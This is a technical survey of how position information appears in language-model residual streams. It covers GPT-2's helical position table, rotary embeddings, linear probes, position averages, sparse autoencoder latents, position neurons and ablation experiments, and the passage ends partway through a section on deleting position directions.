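# Positional features in the residual stream, as recovered by probes and sparse dictionaries

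## The residual stream, positional encodings, probes and sparse autoencoders

Positional features are the parts of a language model's internal activations that depend on a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. Every token has a position, so researchers who try to break activations into interpretable parts eventually encounter these features. Their origin is clear in models such as GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen add no such vector, but their activations still contain information about position.

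### Tokens and the residual stream

All of these models are transformers, which process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.) describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. A token's position is its index in the input, counting from 0. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at position 0 of every input, so the text itself starts at position 1.

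For each token the model holds a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a trained vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the sum for GPT-2, which in the notation used here is

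$$x_t = W_E[\text{token}_t] + W_{\text{pos}}[t] + \sum_c \Delta_c(t).$$

The equation is exact. $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. $W_{\text{pos}}$ is a table of position vectors, which GPT-2 has and the newer models lack. $\Delta_c(t)$ is what component $c$, an attention head or a neuron in an earlier layer, added at position $t$.

Later layers receive only the total. They read it through linear maps, each of which picks out some directions and ignores others, so a position signal can occupy a few directions while information about the word occupies the rest. Whatever a component writes stays in the total until another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, but the architecture doesn't require it.

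### Attention, and why it needs position

Each layer consists of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes every token's vector on its own. Attention runs several heads in parallel; Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists 12 heads in each of 12 layers for the small model. A head multiplies the stream at each token by three trained matrices, which yields a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at token $i$ and the key at token $j$ give a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

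$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{i} \exp(s_{i\ell})}, \qquad j \le i.$$

Finally, the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at token $i$. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns to predict the next token and must not have access to it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, implement the mask by adding minus infinity to the scores of later tokens before the softmax. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the weights $A_{ij}$, which determine which tokens the information comes from, from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what information moves.

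Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on token order. At the word "because", a first-layer head without positional information gives the same output for "Alice paid Bob because" and "Bob paid Alice because", since it sums over the same four tokens with the same scores. The review *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the need for positional encodings to transformers' lack of recurrence and convolution, which older networks used to pick up word order. The argument is exact only for a first layer. In deeper layers, some information about order does get through because of the mask, which makes the vector at each earlier token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

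### Learned and rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 solves the problem at the input. Its learned position embedding is a table of 1,024 trained vectors, one per position, and the stream begins as

$$x_t^{(0)} = W_E[\text{token}_t] + W_{\text{pos}}[t].$$

In a copy of OpenAI's code on DagsHub, both tables start out filled with random numbers, so any regularity in the trained position vectors, such as the smooth curve they trace, comes from training. The position table has 1,024 rows, one for each position.

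Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most open models now use, in *RoFormer*. Each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle proportional to position just before multiplying them, so the model needs no position table and adds no positional vector to the stream. *Translution* (2025), a paper on combining attention with convolution, lays out the order of operations. The head computes queries and keys from the bare token embedding, rotates both, takes the softmax of their product, and applies the resulting weights to unrotated values. The rotated vectors are used only to compute scores, so every layer has to rotate afresh. Textbook accounts can mislead on this point. Xiao and Zhu first present RoPE as a rotation of the token embedding itself, which would leave position in the stream, and treat the rotated vectors as a query and a key only later in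 the derivation.

In two dimensions the rotation for position $m$ is

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so turning forward by $n$ steps and back by $m$ steps amounts to turning by $n - m$ steps: $R(m)^\top R(n) = R(n-m)$. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ this gives

$$(R(m)\,q)^\top (R(n)\,k) = q^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\,k = q^\top R(n-m)\,k.$$

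Only the difference between the two positions remains. As a numerical check, let $\theta$ be 30 degrees, $q = (1, 0)$ and $k = (1, 1)$.

| Query position | Key position | Rotated query | Rotated key | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.366, 1.366) | 1.366 |
| 50 | 48 | (0.5, 0.866) | (1, 1) | 1.366 |
| 50 | 46 | (0.5, 0.866) | (1.366, −0.366) | 0.366 |

Moving both tokens 47 places along changes both rotated vectors but not their dot product, which changes only when the distance between the tokens does, as when the key moves two places further from the query. A real head splits its $d_h$ dimensions into pairs and rotates pair $r$ (counting from 0) by $\theta_r = \text{base}^{-2r/d_h}$ radians per token. With a base of 10,000 and 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000, so the head has both a fine and a coarse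 measure of distance.

EleutherAI's early explainer *Rotary Embeddings* gives the design aim as "preserving relative positional information while discarding absolute position". *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) explains that a rotary model should therefore distinguish the same token at positions 50 and 100 only by its relations to the rest of the text, but trained models readily tell the two occurrences apart.

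The algebra allows this. For fixed $q$ and $k$, the score depends only on the offset, but the head computes both vectors from the stream. Once an earlier layer has written a component that varies with $m$ into $x_m$, the query $W_Q x_m$ also varies with $m$, and the score no longer depends on the offset alone. Such a component must have another source, since the model writes no position at the input. Ruscio and colleagues trace absolute position in three rotary models to the causal mask and to the activation at position 0.

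### Probes, averages and sparse autoencoders

The plainest way to look for position in the stream is a linear probe. A researcher records the stream at one layer for many tokens, along with each token's position, and fits

$$\hat{t} = w \cdot x + b$$

by least squares. Testing on texts outside the fitting set matters, since 768 free weights can match chance patterns in a small sample. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in true position that the predictions account for. A probe can also classify, sorting tokens into ranges of position with $p = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$, and its score is then accuracy against chance.

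A position average needs no fitting. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation $h_{c,t}$ of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation over all texts and positions, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the mean over text $c$ less $\mu$, and $\text{pos}_t$, the position average, is the mean at position $t$ over $C$ texts less $\mu$. With many texts (Song and Zhong used 6,400), the effects of the particular words at position $t$ mostly cancel, leaving the typical effect of the position. They do not cancel at position 0 in a model that always starts with BOS, so the average there mixes the effect of the position with that of the BOS token. On a corpus of web text,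 Song and Zhong found that the position averages were 0.84 times the size of the centred activations in GPT-2 and 0.14 times in the rotary model Llama 2, averaged over layers.

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one along which the average activation moves with position. Suppose the stream had just two coordinates, $x_1 = t + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $t$ is the position and $n$ depends on the word but not on position. The best probe is $w = (1, -1)$, which cancels $n$ and returns $t$ exactly. The average activation, however, moves only along $(1, 0)$ as $t$ changes. This is the position direction, and the probe's weights combine it with a correction for the noise $n$.

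A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

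Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it contributes to the reconstruction. "Feature" is a word for what the model itself represents, and whether a given latent matches one is an empirical matter. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while holding down the number of active latents per token, a count known as L0. The choice of $\sigma$ settles how:

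- ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, and the training loss then includes a penalty on the size of $f$, typically $\lambda \sum_i f_i$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest inputs at each token and zeroes the others, which fixes the count in advance.
- JumpReLU passes an input through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise outputs zero.

A dictionary's width is its number of latents. Sun and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of 16,384 and 32,768 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, about 7 and 14 times the stream's 2,304 dimensions.

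Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit features that are absent from most tokens, such as a mention of a particular city. Every token has a position, so a latent that tracks position may well be dense, which Sun and colleagues define as active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent is a position latent if position explains most of its activation and the token's content explains hardly any. SAEs learn position latents without being trained specifically to find them, because position accounts for enough of the model's activations to be worth reconstructing.

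### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that position is linearly readable from the residual stream, but not that any later layer reads it. GPT-2, for example, adds $W_{\text{pos}}[t]$ to the stream at the start, and later layers need not remove it, so a probe halfway up the network could succeed by reading what remains of that vector. In a rotary model, a successful probe is more informative because some component must have produced the signal, though possibly as a by-product of other work.

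Ruscio and colleagues found that attention heads can largely ignore the positions where probes score highest, though they measured topic rather than position. They trained classifiers to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage belonged to from the residual stream at a single position, where guessing gives 25%. In the rotary model Mistral-7B, the most informative positions reached about 40%, yet no head gave those positions an average attention weight above 0.01. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the positions that drew almost all of some head's attention, with average weights up to 0.99, scored 22%. The topic information in Mistral may still have been used, since an MLP can use what is in the stream at its own token.

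The model's weights are better evidence than a probe, though still indirect. Wang scores how well the matrix $R$ through which one component reads aligns with the matrix $W$ through which another writes, as $\lVert RW \rVert_F / (\lVert R \rVert_F \lVert W \rVert_F)$, and counts GPT-2's position table among the writers. A high score means that a channel exists. Wang distinguishes the channels that the weights permit from the information that passes through them on actual text.

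Showing that a model uses a direction in the residual stream requires an intervention. The experimenter deletes the direction, replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$ for a unit vector $u$, runs the rest of the network, and compares the damage with the effect of deleting a random direction. Wang did this with a two-dimensional subspace and destroyed 82 to 96% of the ability to copy earlier text in six models, which is good evidence that they rely on it. Sun and colleagues ablated latents that they suspected of regulating the model's uncertainty about the next token. But they identified position latents by rank correlation with distance from the start of the input, paragraph or sentence, which is evidence that position can be decoded from these latents, not that the model uses them.

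Even the intervention can mislead if $u$ comes from a probe. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the probe's direction $(1, -1)$ leaves both coordinates equal to $t/2 + n$, and a new probe would still recover position from them, though more noisily. Deleting $(1, 0)$ removes position completely. If an ablation does no damage, the model may ignore position, or the experimenter may have removed the wrong direction.

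## The position signal that GPT-2 adds at its input

Each row of GPT-2 small's position table, $W_{\text{pos}}$, is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the trained rows form a smooth curve with a recognisable shape.

### The helix

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found the shape of the curve with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variance. In a plot of those three, the points trace a helix: as position increases, they circle in two directions and advance along the third. An idealised version, with $t$ counted from the middle of the table, is

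$$p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct).$$

Other people had already noticed two regularities that follow from this shape. Many of the 768 coordinates look roughly like sine waves when graphed against position, since each one mixes the helix's three components. The cosine similarity between two rows also rises and falls periodically with the distance between them. For the ideal helix,

$$p(s)\cdot p(t) = r^2\cos\omega(s-t) + c^2 s t,$$

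and the first term returns to its maximum whenever the gap $s-t$ amounts to a whole number of turns.

The real curve is less regular, especially at its ends. Positions 0 and 1,023 lie off it. The first 100 or so positions are further apart than later ones and lie partly in a different subspace, so leaving them out raises the share of variance that three components explain. Yedidia compared OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2 with five retrained copies from Stanford and saw a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, the largest. The Stanford curves have more loops and are shakier, so the number of turns depends on the details of training.

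Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, ran a similar analysis on twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT, Google models that read a whole text at once and, like GPT-2, learn a position table. Half the variance of the position vectors was captured by 4 to 10 components, compared with 27 to 238 for the word embeddings. The leading components came in pairs, like a sine and a cosine, and each pair had its own frequency. In one ALBERT model, the dominant frequencies were 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over 512 positions.

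They explain the outliers in their own models by noting that BERT and ALBERT always put one special token first and another last, and that the model receives only the sum of the token and position vectors. Adding any vector to the first position's row and subtracting it from the special token's embedding leaves that sum unchanged, so training does not determine either one individually. The argument applies to GPT-2's position 0 only to the extent that the same token always appeared there in training. It does not explain position 1,023, where any token can appear.

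Three components also miss part of GPT-2's position table. About 30 directions capture the table very well. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plot every pair of the top six components and describe the helix as high-dimensional. A sparse autoencoder would need several latents to represent this curve.

### Keeping position apart from the word

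GPT-2's token and position embeddings can be separated after they are added because the two tables occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. A singular value decomposition, which lists the directions a table uses in order of strength, shows this. The position table is strong in a few directions, whereas the token table spreads over many. For each of the token table's 768 directions, one can compute the fraction that lies in the span of the position table's top 30. A random 30-dimensional subspace would give about 0.04 for each direction. The actual overlap is concentrated in the token table's weakest directions, which the token embeddings hardly use.

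The separation is visible even in the raw coordinates. The leading position directions put most of their weight on about 40 of the 768 coordinates, where the token embeddings vary less than elsewhere. However, the token embeddings have a non-zero average on those coordinates, and the position subspace overlaps slightly with the token table's strongest directions. The average probably explains the overlap, because the strongest direction of a table lies close to its mean when the mean has not been subtracted. An offset that all tokens share does little harm, since it carries no information about which word or position is present.

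The first layer's weights match this division. Its query and key matrices align strongly with the leading position directions, so attention scores can depend on position. Its MLP is most sensitive to the leading token directions and largely insensitive to the position directions. Because the input is a sum, each first-layer key also splits into a content part and a fixed position part. *Positional kernels of attention heads* treats this split as exact for the first layer and as a heuristic for later ones.

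One complication is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the stream before each sublayer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias. The division mixes word and position, because the scale depends on both. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, works through the first layer. With the constants absorbed, a token with embedding $e$ at position $t$ contributes

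$$\frac{e}{\lVert e + p_t\rVert} \approx \frac{e}{\sqrt{\lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert p_t\rVert^2}},$$

where the approximation holds because $e$ and $p_t$ are almost perpendicular. The largest cosine similarity that Gibson found between a token and a position vector was 0.15, and that was for a glitch token.

If $\lVert p_t\rVert$ is the same at every position, a word's embedding $e$ has the same strength at every position after normalization. Suppose $\lVert e\rVert = 3$ and $p_t$ is perpendicular to $e$. A position vector of length 4 gives a divisor of 5, while one of length 1 gives 3.16, so the same word would be 58% stronger with the shorter position vector. Gibson measured the lengths in GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. The points of a strict helix get further from the centre towards both ends, so their lengths would not be constant.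 Either the radius narrows towards the ends or the remaining dimensions make up the difference.

### Why a helix

Yedidia left the question open, and the discussion under the post produced three proposals. They are compatible with one another.

One commenter suggested that the helix lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a head's query matrix turns the circular part of the helix back by $n$ steps. The score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ is then

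$$r^2\cos\omega(s - t + n),$$

which peaks at $s = t - n$ for every $t$, with one fixed matrix. This is the trick that rotary embeddings build in by design. A straight line would not allow it. If $p(s) = s\,u$ for some fixed direction $u$, the score is a linear function of $s$, so its maximum always falls at one end of the text and never $n$ tokens back.

Another proposal is that the curve has to be long to keep 1,024 points distinguishable, and if training also keeps the points near the origin, a long curve has to bend. The third proposal is that LayerNorm keeps them there. Points on a line through the origin share a direction and differ only in length, and LayerNorm's division removes differences in length. On this view, a short position table naturally forms a circle, which stretches into another dimension when it gets too crowded.

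The support for all three proposals is indirect. Gibson's stable lengths fit the second and third. In an ALBERT model, Wennberg and Henter rebuilt the table of dot products between positions from a handful of components, and each row was a shifted copy of the row above, as the first proposal requires. They did not study the effect on attention. Behavioural evidence adds a little support. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, a 2025 paper that shifts the positions of whole prompts, reports that GPT-2's top prediction for three short sentences stays the same under moderate shifts, though it is less robust than in rotary models. None of these studies tests the proposals directly by retraining GPT-2 with a changed LayerNorm or position vectors of a different size.

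A more general explanation may lie in the statistics of the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word embeddings form circles and smooth curves when the frequency with which two words occur together depends only on the interval between them, as with months. Something similar could hold for positions if the usefulness of an earlier token depends mainly on how far back it is, but the proof covers word embeddings and does not establish this for $W_{\text{pos}}$. Helices do appear elsewhere, though. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a helix-like curve in a model's layer 5 for the number of characters, a quantity that no input table supplies.

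Any explanation also has to account for models that learn a position table without developing the pattern. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarities between rows of the table for several model families. All sizes of GPT-2 show strong periodicity, including XL, where Yedidia's helix is weak. These findings are compatible because the similarities use every dimension and the helix plot uses only three. In Meta's OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2, but the 125-million model and those from 1.3 to 6.7 billion lack the periodic structure. Galactica, trained on academic papers, is periodic at the smaller sizes, but at 6.7 billion parameters the similarity is closer to a simple decline with distance.

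Architecture alone does not determine the position signal either. Luo and Love examined copies of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles and found only a weak decline over about 450 tokens, with a dip below zero and a rise back. Because the peaks do not line up across models, they doubt that the peaks reflect the hierarchical structure of text.

The OPT results count against the LayerNorm proposal in particular. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) note in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that OPT-350M applies LayerNorm after each sublayer, whereas the other OPT models apply it before, as GPT-2 does. OPT-350M's first attention layer therefore reads its input without normalisation. If normalising the input bent the curve, the other OPT models should look like GPT-2 and OPT-350M should not. Luo and Love found the reverse. The simple version of the proposal therefore looks doubtful,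 though a single odd model cannot rule the proposal out.

### Does GPT-2 need exact positions?

A previous-token head is an attention head that attends mostly to the token before the current one. Later heads use its output to copy repeated text. With a separate vector for each position, such a head could in principle identify the current position, work out the previous one, and attend there. An experiment on GPT-2 small tests whether previous-token heads work this way.

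The experiment replaces each block of neighbouring rows in $W_{\text{pos}}$ with the block's average, so that, for example, ten consecutive positions receive identical vectors. The model is prompted to repeat short strings exactly, after a dozen or so worked examples. It still gives the correct next word more than 99% probability, although it could not distinguish "apple orange" from "orange apple" if the order of nearby words came only from $W_{\text{pos}}$. Blocks of 5, 10 and 20 make little difference, and performance starts to break down at around 50 or 100. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads (head 2 in layer 2, head 3 in layer 3 and head 11 in layer 4, counting from 0) also survive.

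GPT-2 small needs $W_{\text{pos}}$ for rough position but gets local order from the causal mask. Early heads that attend evenly to the preceding tokens write an output to the residual stream that changes from one token to the next, even when the input vectors do not. Blocking every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, while leaving $W_{\text{pos}}$ intact, disrupts the attention pattern of the layer-4 head.

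A second experiment tests where the detail matters by averaging the position component of the stream itself. At layer 2 this component still forms a helix, in almost the same three dimensions as the original. Averaging it in groups of ten positions just before layer 2 badly damages the layer-2 head. Doing the same just before layer 4 has little effect on the layer-4 head, which mostly combines what earlier previous-token heads have written.

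The layer-2 head's method also shows why a look-up, in which the query points straight at the target row, would work badly. On an ideal helix with one turn every 500 positions, the score at the neighbouring row would be lower by only 0.00008 of the peak value, and noise from the token embeddings would hide the difference. With a query that points along the curve, at a tangent, neighbouring scores differ by about 0.0126, some 160 times as much. These scores rise steadily with position, so they would favour the latest tokens if the mask did not remove everything after the current one. The head also gives low scores to tokens that match the current token, which rules out the current token itself and leaves its predecessor with the highest score. As expected from this mechanism, the head works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row.

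This counts against the look-back proposal as an account of short distances, since the previous-token heads work without distinct rows or a peaked score. Heads may still use the rotation for longer distances, and GPT-2 may have other uses for the curve. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between two occurrences of the same token. The toy version of this mechanism requires only that the points vary smoothly with position. The averaging results rest on copying prompts and on plots for a few heads, so they could have missed a modest drop in performance on ordinary text.

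### Position neurons in the first layers

MLP neurons also respond to the position signal. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. On an ideal helix, the weighted sum is a sine wave plus a linear function of position, so a neuron with a threshold can switch on and off at regular intervals, or switch once at some position and stay in its new state.

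Voita and colleagues found both kinds in 2023, in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly zero or active. The researchers fed in full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and computed the mutual information between activity and position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

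Here $f_t$ is how often the neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. They called a neuron positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in one half of the text and never in the other scores 0.69. A neuron that is active on 66% of tokens in one half and 34% in the other just exceeds the threshold, so even neurons with a weak positional preference count as positional.

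The clearest examples are oscillatory neurons, which are active only in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong ones. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another that together cover every position, and none of the ten is redundant. Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. The larger models rely on broader patterns, such as neurons that are inactive before some position, and Voita and colleagues conclude that these models depend less on exact absolute position.

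Oscillatory neurons do not need a periodic table of position embeddings. OPT-125M has such neurons, although Luo and Love found no GPT-2-like periodicity in its table. The neurons do seem to need a table and long training. Voita and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models with and without position embeddings, and only the model with embeddings developed oscillatory neurons. It had them by 300,000 training batches but not by 150,000. The other model still learned neurons that distinguish early positions from late ones.

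*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined small and medium GPT-2 models that Stanford had retrained from five random starting points. It looked for universal neurons, meaning those with a close counterpart in the other four models, as measured across 100 million tokens. In one medium model 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, and in one small model 4.16% did. Using the mutual-information method from the OPT study, the paper also found position neurons with a variety of activation shapes, concentrated in layers 0 to 2, including a set of 20 in the small model.

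Gurnee and colleagues find these neurons somewhat puzzling, because the table $W_{\text{pos}}$ could have learned the same outputs directly. It can hold any function of position, including sharp switches, so the neurons' non-linearity does not explain why they exist. It is also unclear whether the model depends on them. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that zeroing the outputs of universal neurons changed the model's predictions markedly, with the largest effect in the early layers, while zeroing all the other neurons had very little effect. But this test removed the position neurons together with every other universal neuron, including the many in the first two layers that respond to particular words, so it does not isolate the effect of the position neurons.

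## Reading position with probes and averages

Researchers can read GPT-2's position table directly from its weights, but the table describes only the input. To find position in a middle layer, or anywhere in a model without such a table, they have to estimate it from activations by averaging over many texts or training a probe. Both methods give a result on almost any data, but it is harder to tell whether that result reflects position or something that varies with it.

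### The four-part split on a small example

Song and Zhong write each activation as the overall mean plus a position average, a text average and a remainder. Suppose the stream had a single coordinate, and two texts of three tokens produced these activations:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Text B | 5 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Position average | −2 | 0 | +2 | |

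The overall mean is 5. The mean at position 3 is 7, so the position average there is +2. Text A has a mean of 3, so its text average is −2. For text A at position 3, the parts add up to 5 + 2 − 2 = 5, which equals the activation, so the remainder is zero. The remainder is also zero in every other cell, because each step along the text adds the same amount in both texts.

Now suppose that text B has an activation of 7 at every position. The remainders are in brackets.

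| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 (−1) | 3 (0) | 5 (+1) | −2 |
| Text B | 7 (+1) | 7 (0) | 7 (−1) | +2 |
| Position average | −1 | 0 | +1 | |

The position average rises by 1 per token, although text A rises by 2 and text B stays constant. The squared distances from the overall mean add up to 32. The text averages account for 24 of this, the position averages for 4 and the remainder for 4. If text B had fallen from 9 to 7 to 5, all three position averages would be zero and the whole effect of position would be in the remainder.

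Many useful position signals in language depend on the text. For example, a direction that tracks the number of tokens since the last full stop will have different values at position 40 in different texts, so averaging over texts mostly cancels it. The method therefore finds absolute position but misses most boundary-relative position, and a small position average is only weak evidence that a layer holds little position information. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible, partly because it holds information about the individual token, but they did not study it in depth.

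### GPT-2 and Llama 2, layer by layer

Song and Zhong measure the size of the position averages by dividing the strength of their strongest single direction by that of the strongest single direction in all the activations, after subtracting the overall mean. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the activations vary most along a position direction. The ratio is not a share of the total variance, most of which may lie in other directions. Song and Zhong used texts of 512 tokens and dropped the first token, because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

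| Model and text | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.631 | 0.075 |
| GPT-2, code | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.812 | 0.489 | 0.386 | 0.123 |
| Llama 2, web text | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2, code | 0.029 | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.183 |

The column labels run from 0 to 12 for both models, although this Llama 2 has 32 layers, so the depths do not correspond.

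On web text, position dominates GPT-2's strongest direction through the first two-thirds of the layers, then almost disappears from it. Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because its output is used directly to predict the next token. On code, the decline starts at layer 4, so position's contribution to this direction depends on the text as well as the model.

The high values in the middle layers could be left over from the input table. Song and Zhong argue against this because, on random tokens, the average length of GPT-2's activations grows about 110-fold from the input to the last layer, and the cosine similarity between the input and any later layer is close to zero. But they compare whole vectors. If an early layer added the same large vector to every token, the similarity would drop sharply even though the position part hadn't changed. The helix at layer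 2 occupies almost the same three dimensions as the original, which suggests that at least the early layers carry the input signal forward.

The input column serves as a control for Llama 2. A rotary model adds no position embeddings to its token embeddings, so the ratio of 0.03 to 0.04 there can only come from averaging a limited number of texts and from some words tending to appear at certain positions. On web text, the ratio rises to 0.15 after the first layer and barely changes afterwards. On Wikipedia text, it is only 0.06 after the first layer.

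The Llama signal also has a different shape. Stable rank is the total squared strength of a set of directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. For GPT-2's position averages, it is about 1.9 through most of the network, as one would expect from a curve. For Llama 2 on web text, it is 52 at the input, which looks like noise, and 1.00 from the first layer on, which means one direction holds practically all the strength. A few extreme positions would produce this pattern even if all the others were nearly alike. Another estimate, which counts the directions that stand out from noise, gives 8 to 11 in the same layers, so there are weaker position directions too.

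Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, found such extreme positions when they averaged over 32,000 text samples in the same way. In their versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the first four or so tokens have distinct averages after the first layer, and the rest are close together. By layer 7 the averages are spread evenly over all positions. Llama 3 8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, all rotary models, show the same first-layer pattern. A single number for the size of the position signal does not distinguish a few outlying tokens from a smooth curve.

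The shape of position averages does not come from the words in the texts. Song and Zhong fed random tokens to BLOOM, which penalises attention to distant tokens and adds no position vector to the stream, and still found a smooth, low-dimensional curve. Training data does affect the shape. In a four-layer model trained only on addition problems, the position averages jump abruptly from one position to another, and the ten lowest frequencies explain about 50% of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2.

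The split also applies to attention scores. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so it breaks into a position-with-position term, a content-with-content term and two mixed terms. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-with-position term is highest at the token's own position for more than 80% of positions. This favours attention to nearby tokens. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the examples Song and Zhong examined, these heads depend mainly on the content-with-content term, and Song and Zhong conclude that they match tokens and do not memorise distances.

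### Position averages from random tokens

Ordinary text can mix up position and content, since the opening of a document differs from its middle. To avoid this, Wang feeds the rotary Pythia models 32 sequences, each a BOS token followed by 127 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and records the stream at the input of the middle layer. For each position, Wang takes the mean over the sequences and subtracts the overall mean. These are Song and Zhong's position averages, computed on random tokens, and they form the columns of a matrix $\hat\Pi$. Averaging over 32 sequences reduces the random variation between them by a factor of about 5.7, compared with 80 for the 6,400 texts that Song and Zhong used, so Wang's estimate is far noisier.

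Noise matters less for Wang's use of $\hat\Pi$. From the weights alone, Wang computes ten directions that many attention heads read and write, then keeps the two with the highest ratio of position signal to token signal. The position signal of a unit direction $v$ is the share of the squared Frobenius norm of $\hat\Pi$ that lies along $v$, $\lVert\hat\Pi^\top v\rVert^2/\lVert\hat\Pi\rVert_F^2$. For a random direction, this share averages one over the width of the stream.

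To check stability, Wang rebuilt the estimate from 4 to 128 sequences, with three random seeds for each size, and got the same two directions every time. Their position signal was never below 125 times chance, and no rejected direction exceeded 28 times chance. The check is convincing for the choice of two directions from ten, but it covers only Pythia-160m, the smallest of the three Pythia models. It also doesn't test whether the strongest directions of $\hat\Pi$ itself are stable, or whether they track position gradually. More sequences could not settle the last question, because every sequence starts with the same BOS token, which can attend only to itself. The activation at position 0 is therefore the same in all of them, and averaging doesn't reduce its influence.

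### Deleting the position directions

Deleting the two directions chosen from the weights destroys most of a model's copying ability. For comparison, Wang also deleted the top two principal directions of the position matrix, which is $W_{\text{pos}}$ in GPT-2 and $\hat\Pi$ in Pythia. The deletion takes place at the input of every layer, at every position, and again before the final prediction.

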